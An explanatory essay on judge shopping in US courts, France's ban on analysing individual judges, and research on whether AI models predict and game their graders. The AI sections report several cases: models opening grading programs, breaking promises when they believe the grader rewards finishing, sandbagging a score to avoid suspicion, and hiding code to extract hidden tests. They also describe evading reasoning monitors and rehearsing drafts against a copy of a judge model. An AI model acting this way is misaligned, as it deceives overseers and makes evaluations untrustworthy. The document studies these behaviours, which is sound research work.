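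Amarillo, in the Northern District of Texas, also has one federal judge, Matthew Kacsmaryk, a declared opponent of abortion. The Alliance for Hippocratic Medicine, an anti-abortion group based in Tennessee, set up a legal entity in Amarillo and then sued there over the abortion drug mifepristone. In 2023 Kacsmaryk temporarily banned the drug nationwide. The Supreme Court put his order on hold, and the case later failed because the plaintiffs lacked standing, the legal right to bring it.

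In this case, a higher court provided some of the missing evidence about whether the verdict was correct. The plaintiffs had won a favourable verdict without meeting a condition that the law sets for winning, which fits the definition of gaming. But one famous case can't show how often this happens, and higher courts also reverse judges whom no litigant chose.

*The courts where nationwide injunctions are originating* (CBS News) found that, among challenges to Biden's policies that the government appealed, Victoria and Amarillo were the first and third most common venues. Opponents of President Trump have mostly used larger courts, such as those in Massachusetts and Maryland. Daniel and Alex Klerman studied immigration cases under both presidents and report that liberal and conservative plaintiffs both shop for forums but only conservatives shop for judges, according to the abstract in *Klerman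 & Klerman on Forum Shopping and Judge Shopping* (Legal Theory Blog, 2026).

The Brennan Center attributes this partly to opportunity, since most single-judge divisions have conservative judges. Opportunity can't be the full explanation, because Christian Helmers and Brian Love identified almost a dozen single-judge divisions with a relatively liberal judge, according to Santa Clara University's *Leavey professor Christian Helmers teams with Santa Clara law professor Brian Love*. Liberal plaintiffs may need these divisions less if the judges in a large liberal court are alike enough.

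### What happened when courts spread the cases

The first attempt to disperse patent cases changed where plaintiffs could sue. In 2017 the Supreme Court ruled that a patent owner must sue an American company either where it is incorporated or where it has infringed the patent and has a regular place of business. Few technology companies had offices near Marshall, but many had them in Austin, which is in the same federal district as Waco, where Albright became a judge in 2018.

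In July 2022 the Western District of Texas ordered that patent cases filed in Waco go at random to one of twelve judges. A plaintiff's chance of drawing Albright fell from certainty to less than 10%, although many new cases still reached him because they were related to ones he already had. A 2024 order required parties to give a good reason when asking to transfer a case to him.

The orders reduced his share. Albright handled 77% of the district's patent litigation in 2022, according to Bloomberg Law's *Judge Albright's Exit to Reverberate Among Texas Patent Cases* (2026). In the year to April 2026 he received just over 130 patent cases, compared with the several hundred a year that plaintiffs once filed in Waco. He left the bench in August 2026.

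But plaintiffs could still choose other predictable judges. Three judges in other single-judge divisions in Texas received more patent filings than Albright that year. One was David Counts, in the Midland division of Albright's district. The 2022 order did not apply to new filings there. Some of Counts's cases may have come through the Waco lottery, so the figures don't show how many plaintiffs filed in Midland to get him. In 2025 he heard 5% of all new US patent cases and Gilstrap, in Marshall, heard 19%, according to ip fray's *Judge Alan D. Albright, known for transforming Texas' Western District* (2026).

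The country's busiest patent judge received about a third of new patent cases in 2015, about a quarter in 2021 and a fifth in 2025. That share has fallen, but after two reforms the busiest judge is again Gilstrap, as in 2015.

The Judicial Conference, which makes policy for the federal courts, adopted the broader reform in March 2024. U.S. Courts' *Conference Acts to Promote Random Case Assignment* (2024) explains that the policy calls for assigning judges at random from across the district in civil cases that seek to block or compel state or federal action. The Conference reasoned that hearing a case at the nearest courthouse matters less when the ruling may affect a whole state or the country.

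Within days, after protests from judges and Republican senators, the Conference's case-management committee issued guidance calling the policy a recommendation that it could not force courts to follow, the ABA Journal's *U.S. courts clarify policy limiting 'judge shopping'* reported. The Northern District of Texas, which includes Amarillo, declined to adopt it. Its chief judge said the district was too large and random assignment would cause logistical problems, KERA News (2024) reported.

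Districts in Florida, Indiana, Kentucky, Massachusetts, Pennsylvania and Virginia changed their rules to comply. By 2025 almost every federal district was following the guidance, according to CBS News, and Vladeck named the Northern District of Texas as the only real holdout. But most districts already drew judges at random before 2024, so the policy mattered most in the few that did not, and a plaintiff looking for a predictable judge needs only one such district.

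Daniel and Alex Klerman conclude from the limited evidence so far that neither the 2024 policy nor the Supreme Court's 2025 limit on nationwide injunctions has curbed forum or judge shopping. The federal government may now be doing it too. Fanone (2026) describes the Justice Department steering major cases to the Northern District of Texas after losing elsewhere, though the source, *Trump's DOJ Lost in Five Cities*, is a partisan newsletter post that relays New York Times reporting. A Republican senator has introduced a bill to curb judge shopping, but court observers expect it to make little difference, according to Law360's *GOP Bill To Curb Judge Shopping May Have Limited Effect*.

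Individual judges have had some success discouraging judge shopping on their own. The Brennan Center reports that advocacy groups stopped seeking nationwide injunctions from one Texas judge after he revised his published practices to discourage it.

### Drawing again

A lottery determines which judge hears a case only if the parties have to accept the result. If a quarter of the judges in a pool would favour a plaintiff, one draw gives the plaintiff a 25% chance of getting a favourable judge, but being able to withdraw and refile twice raises that chance to 58%.

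Lawyers challenging an Alabama law that barred certain medical procedures for transgender minors were accused of trying something similar. They filed several complaints in two of the state's federal districts, sought to have cases reassigned, and dropped cases before filing again with different plaintiffs. In a proceeding known as *In re Vague*, a panel of judges found misconduct by eleven lawyers. The panel concluded that they had tried to steer their cases to a judge they thought favourable and, in particular, to avoid Judge Liles Burke, as National Review recounted.

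In February 2025 Burke sanctioned three of them, publicly reprimanding the two lead lawyers. 1819 News quotes him calling the refiling "a calculated effort to subvert the rule of law". But the refiled case had ended up with Burke anyway, and he had granted the emergency relief the plaintiffs wanted, according to the ABA Journal's *Federal judge sanctions 3 LGBTQ rights lawyers*. If the lawyers had predicted that he would rule against them, they were wrong at that stage of the case, but he still sanctioned them for acting on the forecast.

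Whether the lawyers broke any rule is still in dispute. Federal procedure generally lets plaintiffs withdraw a case without permission before the defendant answers it. Seven law professors told the appeals court that federal law does not forbid judge shopping (Arnold, 2025, *Law Profs Urge 11th Circ. To Toss Judge-Shopping Sanctions*). The lawyers say they only wanted a randomly assigned judge, but the Alabama judges reject that explanation (Boysen, 2025, *Judge-Shopping Sanctions Order Must Stand, 11th Circ. Told*). In January 2026, two of the lawyers were still asking the appeals court to overturn the sanctions and accused the judges of trying to "rewrite" the federal rules (Maher, 2026, *Attys Rip Judge-Shopping Sanctions As Bid To 'Rewrite' Rules*).

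### The defence of choosing

James Ho (2025), a federal appeals judge, defends the plaintiff's choice of venue in *Forum Shopping, Forum Shaming, and the Fear of Being Booed*. Congress decides where courts sit and often gives plaintiffs several lawful venues. Lawyers have a duty to serve their clients, so they will choose the venue that helps most. Ho argues that a division with one judge is no more suspicious than a small town with one supermarket, and that people who live there should not have to take their cases to a judge hundreds of miles away.

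Ho also thinks critics object selectively. The Biden Justice Department sued Texas over barriers on the border near Del Rio, which has its own federal court, but filed more than 200 miles away in Austin. California's attorney general files certain suits in San Francisco and Maryland's files some in Greenbelt, where presidents of one party appointed every judge they might draw. National Review adds that the 2024 policy would not affect such courts, and contrasts the outrage over Texas with the muted reaction to the Alabama case. Ho thinks the criticism should be aimed at judges who tilt their decisions to attract cases, a practice called forum selling that critics of judge shopping also oppose.

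Vladeck disputes the point about distance, arguing that people in small towns could still file locally under the proposed reforms and that judges would at most have to travel more. Distance is still a practical problem in the Western District of Texas, which covers 93,000 square miles.

The harder disagreement is over whether choosing a group of judges differs from choosing one. In *Ending Judge-Shopping in Cases Challenging Federal Law*, Mead calls the two categorically different because choosing an individual judge lets a plaintiff pick an outlier. Ho's examples show that the difference shrinks when everyone in the group would rule the same way. But the party of the appointing president is a much cruder guide to a judge's rulings than the judge's own record, and some Republican appointees have ruled against Trump. When Vladeck wrote, ten of the eleven active judges in the Northern District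 of Texas were Republican appointees. Random assignment there would hardly change the odds of drawing a Republican appointee, but it would stop plaintiffs from choosing the judge whose rulings they liked best.

To end judge shopping, Daniel and Alex Klerman recommend a nationwide lottery for cases of national importance, so that plaintiffs could not get a friendlier judge by filing in a different district. *Procedure, Substance, and Judge Shopping* argues that piecemeal reforms are unlikely to stop a practice that so many litigants find useful, and suggests giving defendants some choice of judge too.

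## Why did France ban the analysis of individual judges, and what did the ban achieve?

To try to stop litigants from choosing their judges, American courts have changed how they assign cases. In France, it has instead been a crime since 2019 to use judges' names to analyse or predict how they decide.

### From open records to a criminal offence

The ban grew out of a plan to make the courts more transparent. French courts had traditionally published only a selection of decisions they considered legally interesting. A law of 7 October 2016 called for all decisions to be published online, free of charge. This will eventually cover nearly two million decisions a year, according to the Ministère de la Justice's *Rapport sur l'évolution de l'open data des décisions de justice* (2025), known as the Ludet report after its chairman. Legislators added the requirement by amendment, without studying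 its likely effects. Part of its appeal was that it could make rulings more predictable. Bertrand Louvel, then president of France's highest civil and criminal court, had said six months earlier that putting every decision online would let lawyers and judges see trends and make rulings easier to foresee.

In the same year, the website Supra Legem showed what such data could reveal about individual judges. Michaël Benesty, a lawyer and machine-learning specialist, built it with Anthony Sypniewski. Benesty's analysis of asylum rulings found that some judges rejected almost every request and others very few, according to the legal scholars Malcolm Langford and Mikael Rask Madsen in *France Criminalises Research on Judges* (Verfassungsblog, 2019). They call the evidence of bias compelling because the sample was large and cases went to judges at random. Random assignment would rule out the possibility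 that the stricter judges simply received weaker cases, but it wouldn't show which judges were deciding correctly.

Writing as pommedeterresautee in *Rapport Cadiet to Article 33*, Benesty remembers the project differently, as a side tool for tax work. It labelled rulings by topic and winner so that users could find those that went a particular way. Benesty says the aim was not to score judges, and that their names did not improve the model.

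Judges' unions were more concerned about what others might do with judges' names. They gave their views to an official inquiry led by Loïc Cadiet, which reported in 2017, and Benesty summarises the hearing notes. One union of administrative judges complained that Supra Legem had ranked judges by their immigration rulings. It feared that people would label judges as for or against foreigners, and that litigants would use the labels to demand a different judge. The Union syndicale des magistrats, the largest union in the ordinary courts, warned of forum shopping and of pressure from the media and from judges' own managers. The Syndicat de la magistrature disagreed about the remedy and wanted published decisions to keep the names, on the principle that judges should not hide.

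Parliament was divided too. The Senate voted for wording meant to prevent any risk of identifying judges, according to a note by the Union syndicale des magistrats (2025). The National Assembly's law committee restored the government's version, which hid the parties' names but usually left the judges'. The Assembly then added a ban on using judges' names for profiling. Terlier, Forteza and colleagues (2018) wrote in *Amendement n° 1425* that they wanted to prevent rankings showing, for example, that one judge was harsher than another or sided more often with women than with men. The ban became part of Article 33 of the justice reform law of 23 March 2019.

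The Constitutional Council, which reviews French laws before they take effect, had upheld the ban two days earlier in decision 2019-778 DC. It accepted that profiling judges from their rulings could lead to pressure on them, or to litigants choosing courts strategically in ways that would distort justice. It also rejected the objection that the ban upset the balance between the parties to a case.

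### What the law forbids

Article 33 forbids reusing the identity data of judges and court clerks to evaluate, analyse, compare or predict their professional practices. The French term for judges, *magistrats*, also covers prosecutors. The ban applies to any reuse with this purpose or effect, so a researcher could break it without intending to profile anyone. Violations carry the same penalties as unfairly collecting personal data, up to five years in prison and a fine of €300,000.

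Published decisions can still include judges' names. The president of a court can hide a judge's name if publishing it would threaten someone's safety or privacy, but this requires a decision in each case. Predicting a ruling from the facts and the law, or comparing one court with another, also remains lawful as long as the analysis does not use the judge's identity.

It is less clear whether the ban covers a study like Zambrano's, which replaced judges' names with code names, because someone must first use the names to sort the rulings by judge. The ban's wording doesn't specify how thoroughly researchers would have to disguise judges to be safe from prosecution, a question Langford and Madsen raised in 2019.

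### The arguments for and against

The judges mainly argue that the analysis could undermine their independence. If a website compares a judge's rulings with the average, the judge may drift towards the average even when the case calls for something else. The Union syndicale des magistrats adds that such comparisons never measure whether the rulings followed the law. A criminal court's presiding judge may also get a reputation for leniency from decisions made by a panel whose members change at almost every hearing.

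The point about panels also weakens the union's argument about forum shopping. If a judge's statistics mostly reflect colleagues' votes, they should rarely help a litigant find a favourable judge. Statistics that do predict a judge's behaviour probably reveal a real difference between judges, which the public has some reason to know about. The worry about pressure on judges applies in both cases, because even a misleading ranking can embarrass a judge.

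Langford and Madsen accept that judges need protection from harassment but think the ban goes much too far. They read it as covering ordinary legal scholarship as well as statistics, because scholars routinely attribute doctrines to particular judges or groups of judges. They argue that the ban probably violates the right to free expression in the European Convention on Human Rights. The European Court of Human Rights allows states to restrict expression to protect the authority of the courts, but only if the restriction is necessary and proportionate. Langford and Madsen doubt that a blanket ban with a five-year maximum sentence can meet that test. The Constitutional Council's approval does not settle the question, because the Council reviews laws against the French constitution, not treaties.

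They also object that the ban protects inconsistency. They argue that nobody benefits when judges contradict one another, and that outsiders can't press for improvement if they aren't allowed to show where the contradictions are. The ban may also make it harder to challenge a biased judge. The lawyers who argue before France's highest courts told Ludet's group that asking for a judge's removal can require knowledge of that judge's career. A pattern in the judge's past rulings might be relevant evidence, but compiling it could be an offence.

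A law can stop a company from publishing a judge's record much more easily than it can stop lawyers from remembering how the judge ruled. A large firm can pool what its lawyers have learned from hundreds of hearings, and the state is a party to every challenge to an immigration decision. Someone with a single case has no such experience. A public website could narrow that gap, though probably not close it. A trade body for the information industry told Ludet's group that opening the data had mostly favoured those with the money and technical skill to exploit it.

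### What changed after 2019

Ludet's group heard from more than 60 people and found no prosecutions under the ban. Legal publishers and technology companies seem to have obeyed it. The co-founder of Prédictice, a French analytics company, called the law "a complete shame for our democracy" but expected it to have no effect on the company's clients, who included 2,000 lawyers. ABA Journal's *France bans publishing of judicial analytics and prompts criminal penalty* reported that the company would probably analyse courts instead of individual judges.

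The ban does not appear to have held back the French legal technology industry as a whole. In 2025 an economy ministry official called it one of the most dynamic in Europe and credited free access to court decisions. Publishers and technology companies told Ludet's group that removing judges' names altogether would not affect them, since they couldn't lawfully exploit the names anyway.

The ban's effect on private forecasting is harder to assess. The group believes that people still profile judges discreetly, partly for forum shopping, and that some start with just a search engine. It also considers the ban practically unenforceable against people abroad. It took the lack of prosecutions as a sign that the offence doesn't work, but this is weak evidence by itself, because there would also be no prosecutions if everyone obeyed the law. The group's belief that discreet profiling continues might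 support its conclusion, but the report gives no figures for how common this is.

The Union syndicale des magistrats wrote in 2025 that the dangers it had warned about, including forum shopping, had largely come true. It gave no figures either. Neither the union nor Ludet's group compared forum shopping before and after 2019, so their accounts can't show whether the ban reduced it.

Even a good comparison would be hard to interpret, because most of the data became available after the ban. The government issued the main decree on publishing court decisions in 2020 and a timetable in 2021. Commercial court decisions went online at the end of 2024, and many criminal decisions were not due until the end of 2026. If forum shopping rose over this period, the new data might have caused the rise while the ban limited it.

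### The attempt to hide the names

Ludet's group recommended almost unanimously that courts remove the names of judges, clerks and lawyers from decisions before publishing them online. The names would still appear in the original decisions, and the public could still attend hearings.

Ludet's group based part of its reasoning on the ban. In 2017, supporters of publishing judges' names could say that the names made case law easier to understand and predict. The group argued that once the law had forbidden that use, it was hard to see what benefit justified the risks. This argument overlooks another reason for publishing names. The Syndicat de la magistrature and several lawyers' unions had said that citizens should be able to see who decides on their behalf.

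The evidence that open data endangered judges was limited. In the one confirmed incident that the hearings linked directly to the data, holidaymakers demanded that a judge explain rulings they had found online. Most threats against judges came earlier, around the time of the trial. The group described its recommendation as a precaution.

Article 10 of a 2026 government bill on criminal justice would have hidden the identities of judges, prosecutors and clerks in all decisions published as open data. Members of the National Assembly proposed deleting the article. Houlié (2026), in *Amendement n° 6*, argued that hiding the names would make case law harder to analyse, weaken the rights of the defence and risk leaving court data in private hands. K/Bidi, Castor and colleagues (2026), in *Amendement n° 26*, predicted that well-funded companies would build their own databases or reconstruct what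 was missing, while citizens and independent researchers lost access.

Ludet's group had proposed letting companies pay for licences to fuller versions of decisions while the public received redacted ones, which could have widened this gap. But the publishers said they needed the parties' names for their work, not the judges', so the licences might not have given them an advantage in predicting judges.

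The Assembly adopted the amendments, dated late June, and the text it passed on 7 July marks Article 10 as deleted. The final version, the Sénat's *Projet de loi sur la justice criminelle et le respect des victimes* (2026), passed on 9 July and contains nothing about judges' names. On 23 July the Constitutional Council approved most of the law but struck out a measure on the use of recreational DNA tests, according to LCP's *Justice criminelle* (2026). The bill became law no. 2026-651 the same day. Its Article 10 now covers pre-trial detention and other points of criminal procedure, according to the Direction des affaires criminelles et des grâces' *Entrée en vigueur des dispositions pénales de la loi n° 2026-651* (2026).

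The law therefore left the 2019 compromise in place. Anyone can read which judge made a decision, but comparing that judge with others is a crime. The ban does little to stop people from profiling judges in private, because the data they need are still online. The compromise does keep the names available for other uses, such as checking who decided a particular case.

### Forbidding, hiding and removing

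Forbidding people to predict an overseer's verdicts is different from hiding the data they would need, and both are different from removing the variation that makes predictions useful.

Suppose a claim pays €100,000 if it succeeds, and a court has three judges who would allow it with probabilities of 30%, 50% and 70%. If the court assigns a judge at random, the claim's expected value is €50,000. A claimant who both knows the judges' habits and can choose among them will pick the third, which raises the expected value by €20,000, to €70,000.

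Anyone willing to break a ban on analysis can still gain that €20,000. The threat of punishment is most effective against people who publish their results and have a reputation to lose, such as companies and university researchers, and least effective against a litigant who makes a forecast, uses it once and tells nobody. In France, the people most likely to obey the ban were therefore those who would have shared their findings.

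Hiding the data makes the forecast harder to make, even for people who would ignore a ban. Luxembourg withholds judges' names from published decisions, according to the Union syndicale des magistrats. The Ludet report describes two less direct methods. German courts usually leave the names in but publish only about 1% of their decisions, and Spain publishes a great many decisions in a format that hinders bulk analysis. People in the courtroom still know who the judge is, so a firm with enough cases can keep its own records and collect some of the €20,000, while most of its opponents can't.

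If all three judges had a 50% chance of allowing the claim, the €20,000 gain from choosing among them would disappear, however much the claimant knew about them. Appeals, clearer laws and judges' knowledge of one another's rulings can all bring judges' decisions closer together. France's highest court had hoped that open data would help by making case law more consistent. The ban partly works against that aim. Outsiders can still compare courts, but a court's average hides differences between its judges.

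The pressure towards the average that French judges feared could shrink such differences. This would reduce forum shopping, but it would improve justice only if the average ruling were better than the rulings it replaced. If all three judges came to allow a bad claim 70% of the time, claimants would have no reason to shop for a judge, even though each judge would usually rule wrongly on that claim.

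The same problem arises when the overseer is a program that grades an AI system. If every grader is an identical copy, the system gains nothing by choosing between them, but all the copies make the same errors. Forbidding the system to reason about its grader, or hiding which grader it faces, may not help much in training either, because a model can drift towards a grader's errors without predicting them.

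## Can AI systems predict their overseers' verdicts today?

To benefit from predicting its overseer's verdicts, an AI system has to act on its predictions, and they have to be right. There is good evidence that some AI models make predictions about their graders and act on them. The evidence that those predictions are accurate is weaker, and depends on whether the overseer is a program, an ordinary user or an expert.

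### How often models reason about their graders

Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, so researchers can search it for metagaming. OpenAI's Schoen and Nitishinskaya ran the same tests on o3 at successive points in its training, known as *checkpoints*, and an automated monitor flagged any metagaming. This stretch of training rewarded capability and came before any safety training.

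On alignment tests, the share of samples in which the model wrote that it was in such a test rose from 2% to 20.6%, although the training included no alignment tasks. On difficult engineering tests that share stayed at zero, but metagaming in the broader sense rose on both kinds of test. In the test that tempted the model to falsify a log, the share of samples with metagaming rose steadily while the reasoning stayed about the same length, so the model wasn't simply writing more.

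The model's skill at recognising tests may not have changed much, since it did not get significantly better over the same period at telling test transcripts from real ones when asked afterwards. It seems to have become more likely to mention being tested, particularly when it had a reason to. In one test, such mentions increased over training when the instructions stated that a score above a threshold would block the model's release, but not when they stated that a score *below* the threshold would block it.

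Safety training reduced metagaming unevenly. In an impossible programming task, metagaming fell only from 62.1% of samples to 58.3% in the released model. In the log test, it fell from 54.9% to 2.7%, and misbehaviour fell from 95.2% to 0.7%. OpenAI does not yet know whether the model learned to behave well for the right reasons or learned to leave the reasoning out. Some metagaming was already hard to spot because late checkpoints used words such as "watchers" and "scoreboard" for whatever was overseeing them, which researchers found only by reading many transcripts.

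Metagaming appears to be rare in ordinary use, judging by models' written reasoning. Reviewers confirmed it in about 0.01% of conversations in a sample of OpenAI's internal coding traffic and about 0.03% of replies in a sample of ChatGPT traffic. The two figures cover different models and shouldn't be compared. No model in the confirmed cases showed any awareness that it was in real use. A model can think about a grader and still be wrong about it, as was the model that recognised an alignment test but misjudged what the test rewarded.

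### Changing what a model believes about its grader

A model can mention a grader and then ignore it, or act on a belief about the grader that it never writes down. Højmark and colleagues at OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, therefore changed models' beliefs about the grader and measured whether the models' behaviour changed as a result.

One of their experiments used quotation marks. In the programming language Python, text can go between single or double quotation marks, and the program runs identically either way. The experiment had four steps:

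1. The researchers described a fictional world in which OpenAI's automatic code grader gives higher scores for single quotes, while OpenAI's leadership wants double quotes. A language model expanded the description of each preference into about 4,600 documents, such as news articles, memos and academic papers.
2. They trained one copy of the model on these documents.
3. They trained a second copy on documents with the two preferences swapped.
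4. They gave both copies the same programming tasks and counted how often each used single quotes.

If *R* is the share of answers with single quotes, the measure of reward-seeking is

*R*(grader wants single, leadership wants double) − *R*(grader wants double, leadership wants single).

A positive gap means the model sides with the grader, and a negative gap means it sides with the leadership. The researchers put the preferences in documents rather than in the instructions, because a capable model might treat stated preferences as a test and respond to what the tester seems to want. The documents describe only what each party rewards, because the copies might simply have imitated any AI models described as complying.

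To check the method, the researchers trained three versions of gpt-oss-120b, a model that OpenAI lets anyone download, to please the grader, the leadership or users. The method mostly identified whom each version had been trained to please. Its failures involved the version trained to please users, which leaned slightly towards the grader on three of four sets of tasks. The researchers blame that version's training, partly because the original model already favoured the grader. The method also measured a stronger preference for the grader on one style choice in a version of the model that had learned to cheat on coding tests. The average gap in the grader's favour was 86 percentage points, compared with 33 in the original.

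They then applied the method to four checkpoints of o3 from before its safety training, using three style choices and 14 sets of coding tasks. The average gap in the grader's favour grew from the earliest checkpoint to the latest, whether the opposing party was the leadership, users or a fictional European law. The gap changed comparatively little when the documents set two of those other parties against each other, so later checkpoints weren't just more inclined to obey anyone they had read about. The gap in the grader's favour clearly grew on short Python problems, but results were mixed on longer programming exercises that are closer to real work.

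Because quotation marks are harmless, the researchers repeated the experiment, testing honesty instead. In one set of documents, the grader rewarded finishing the task by any means and the leadership demanded honesty. In the other set, the roles were reversed. The model then had to promise a supervisor not to use a file-editing tool that it needed to finish its task. The table shows how often it broke the promise.

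| Checkpoint | Grader believed to reward finishing | Grader believed to reward honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

A rate near 0% or 100% has little room to move, so for style choices the researchers compared odds instead of percentages. The change of belief roughly doubled the early checkpoint's odds of breaking its promise and multiplied the late checkpoint's odds by almost seventy. The log-falsification test also showed a small gap early in training and a large one late.

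The late checkpoint's beliefs about the grader shifted its behavior in both directions. It already broke the promise at close to the 87% rate before reading any documents, so believing that the grader rewarded honesty made the larger difference. With that belief, it broke fewer promises than the early checkpoint, even though its fictional leaders wanted the task finished.

But the researchers supplied the predictions in these experiments, and the predictions were false. The results therefore show how models use predictions about their graders, not whether models can make accurate ones.

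### Awareness that models do not write down

Some beliefs about graders never appear in a model's written reasoning. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), its report on testing Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, describes a search for such beliefs in the models' internal activity. Researchers used a tool that puts this activity into words and checked the results with *probes*. These are simple detectors they built by comparing the model's activity on contrasting examples.

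Anthropic found that unstated awareness of a grader was common in some training tasks, mainly coding tasks with graders that were easy to exploit. Usually this seemed to be only a passive belief that someone or something would grade the work. In some cases, though, the evidence suggested that the model was deliberately trying to satisfy the grader it assumed was there. A third technique did not detect any grader awareness, which Anthropic attributes to the technique's limitations.

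The researchers then suppressed the internal patterns associated with grader awareness while the model worked. Three habits that they believed graders had encouraged became less common, and the model earned less reward on the same tasks, so grader awareness was affecting what the model did. But the changes were mostly superficial, involving habits of style and presentation that weren't obviously desirable, and the researchers saw no severe increase in misbehaviour. The patterns were less active in real use than in the relevant training tasks. In another experiment, making the training tasks look more like real use changed some of the same habits but reduced grader awareness only modestly, so something besides grader awareness must also have been driving them.

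Højmark and colleagues recount a case from an Anthropic system card in which a Claude Mythos model obtained the correct answers without authorisation. It deliberately submitted a worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". The model predicted what would make an overseer suspicious and used that prediction to hide what it had done.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) uses the term *oversight gaming* for the harmful cases, where the model acts on its metagaming in a way that undermines what the test result is supposed to mean. The card also warns that the model's awareness of being tested limits what its good results on alignment tests can show.

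According to the list of findings in Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026), OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising tests than GPT-6 Astra, and that in some tests it was better at evading monitors that read its reasoning. Mowshowitz, a commentator on AI, concludes that later versions will always know when they are in a test unless OpenAI changes course. That prediction goes beyond the reported findings, which show only an increase from one version to the next.

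Recognising a test is only part of predicting its verdict, because the model must also work out which answer will pass. Evading a monitor is closer to prediction, since the model has to judge what the monitor will miss. For GPT-6 Astra, the evidence of evasion came largely from tests in which OpenAI instructed the model to evade monitoring, so it is stronger evidence that the model can do this than that it tends to.

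### Is the model just working out what the task requires?

A model that reasons about what hidden tests might check may only be filling in a vague specification, much as a student who wonders what the examiner is looking for is usually trying to understand the question. If so, much of the "grader" talk in the model's reasoning is ordinary inference about the task, and an increase in such talk could mean that the model is interpreting tasks more carefully.

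Højmark and colleagues ran into this problem in their early trials, which taught a model only one party's preference. A model trained to please OpenAI's leadership read that European law favoured a certain coding style. It reasoned that the leadership must endorse the law, and adopted the style. The researchers could not tell from its behaviour whom it was trying to please. Likewise, a model that learns what a grader rewards may reasonably conclude that users want the same thing. The researchers call this inference *belief transfer*, and because of it they later used two parties with conflicting preferences.

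That design answers much of the objection. If a model has learned that the leadership demands honesty but breaks its promise because the grader rewards finishing, it cannot be doing what it thinks the leadership wants. The objection also cannot explain why a checkpoint of o3 gave an even number to a user who had asked for an odd one.

The researchers still can't rule out that an unnoticed difference between the documents made the grader's wishes more persuasive. The promise test is also artificial. If a model takes it for a graded exercise, it might treat the grader's wishes as the point, and might not believe that it is deceiving a real supervisor. The objection also fits the passive awareness in Anthropic's models and much of o3's metagaming quite well.

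Whether a model can game its overseer depends less on its goal than on whether it predicts the verdict correctly. A model whose only goal is to understand the task and one whose only goal is to score well may both learn to predict the grader accurately. Their behavior differs only where the grader rewards something other than what the user wants.

### A program, a typical user and an expert

A grading program's verdict is often the easiest to predict, because the criteria are fixed and a model may be able to find them instead of having to guess them. Checkpoints of o3 searched for the grading program or opened it in up to a third of samples on tests designed to reveal reward-seeking. Højmark and colleagues report that METR, an independent evaluator, found that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol hid code in its intermediate submissions to extract information about a task's hidden tests.

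Predicting a typical user's approval means predicting an average. Suppose 80% of users prefer the shorter of two answers. A model that always predicts a preference for the shorter one will be wrong about one user in five, but almost never wrong about which answer a large group prefers. Developers train models on many people's ratings, which gives the models practice at predicting this average but helps less with predicting the approval of an individual who wants something unusual.

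Success with programs may not carry over to users either. Mowshowitz (2026) complains in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* that GPT-6.2 Astra is very good at pursuing what an AI grader will rate highly but has extreme difficulty working out what the user wanted. This is one commentator's impression, not a measurement.

An expert's considered judgment is harder still to predict. The best evidence comes from *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026), which tests whether models can tell which of two AI safety research proposals experienced researchers prefer. Four researchers scored the proposals for each research question, discussed their disagreements in pairs, and revised their scores. Baig and colleagues kept only the judgments that researchers were strongly confident about, and only pairs of proposals whose scores differed by at least two points out of five, which left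 92 pairs.

Scores from other researchers favoured the same proposal 77% of the time, which gives an estimate of how well a human expert would do. The best model, Claude Fable 5, chose that proposal 60% of the time, where guessing would score 50%. With so few pairs, each model's score has a margin of error of about plus or minus ten points, so even the best result is barely distinguishable from guessing. It was also the highest of many scores, which makes it more likely that luck helped. Almost all the models scored within two standard deviations of chance, including some that lead on general tests of agents.

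Fable 5 did better, at 69%, on 74 pairs in which the two proposals answered different research questions. When both answered the same question, models seemed to give too much weight to how directly each proposal addressed it. Baig and colleagues think future models could close the gap with humans. Models have also struggled to predict a whole field's verdict. *TastyBench*, an early-stage project, found leading models "quite bad" at predicting how quickly research papers would collect citations, though its authors suspect citations are a flawed measure of quality.

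TASTE may understate how well a determined forecaster could predict verdicts, because it does not test how well a model predicts a particular researcher's scores after studying that researcher's past ones. Similar information gave Zambrano's models of French judges their small advantage.

The test's 92 pairs are unusually clear cases, so it overstates how well the forecaster can predict verdicts. Before the discussions and the filtering, researchers agreed with one another only 53% of the time. Some of that disagreement came from lasting differences of opinion about which techniques would work, which a forecaster could learn, and some came from accidents, such as one researcher misreading a proposal the first time. Nobody can forecast a misreading from an expert's record, so such accidents make the expert harder to game but also less reliable.

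### Rehearsing against a copy

Anyone who has a judge model's *weights* (the numbers adjusted during training), instructions and settings can privately run a copy and revise a draft until it passes. A human reviewer who saw fifty versions of the same bad report, by contrast, would get tired or suspicious and would probably tell someone.

If the judge always gives the same verdict on the same draft, a copy of the judge predicts it perfectly. Many judge models include some randomness, but this is a weaker defence when the author can run the copy repeatedly to estimate how often a draft would pass. Suppose the judge would pass one bad draft 30% of the time and another 60% of the time. One trial of each could easily make the first draft look more likely to pass. After a hundred trials of each, the author knows both rates to within about ten points and can submit the second draft. The real verdict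 is still uncertain, but the author can keep revising until the copy passes a draft almost every time.

A model closely related to the judge can also help an author predict the judge's verdicts. Suppose a judge wrongly passes 5% of bad answers, and a related model correctly predicts 90% of its verdicts, both on the bad answers it would pass and on those it would fail. By the formula given earlier, if an author submits only the bad answers that the related model passes, the judge will pass 32% of them instead of 5%. The related model might be an earlier version of the judge, or a public model that the judge's developer started from. When a company uses one of its own models to grade another, the model being evaluated may itself be closely related to its judge.

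Practicing against a related model works only if that model makes the same mistakes as the judge, and general agreement between the two does not guarantee this. Lyu and colleagues' judges responded so differently to a lone brace that a system practicing how to cheat the stricter one would not have discovered the other's weakness. Posner and Saran's results with GPT-4o suggest that practice can also fail when the related model and the judge have different instructions.

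Without the judge's weights or a related model, an author could collect many of the judge's past verdicts and train a model to imitate them. The same method works in principle on a human expert, but even a busy expert leaves a record of only hundreds or thousands of decisions, while a judge model can produce as many as someone will pay for. A model in training doesn't need an imitation, because the real judge grades its attempts repeatedly.

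## What happens when a model is trained against an evaluator it can learn?

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) argues that training on an overseer's verdicts can favour a model that reports what the overseer will believe over one that reports the truth.

### The truth-teller and the simulator

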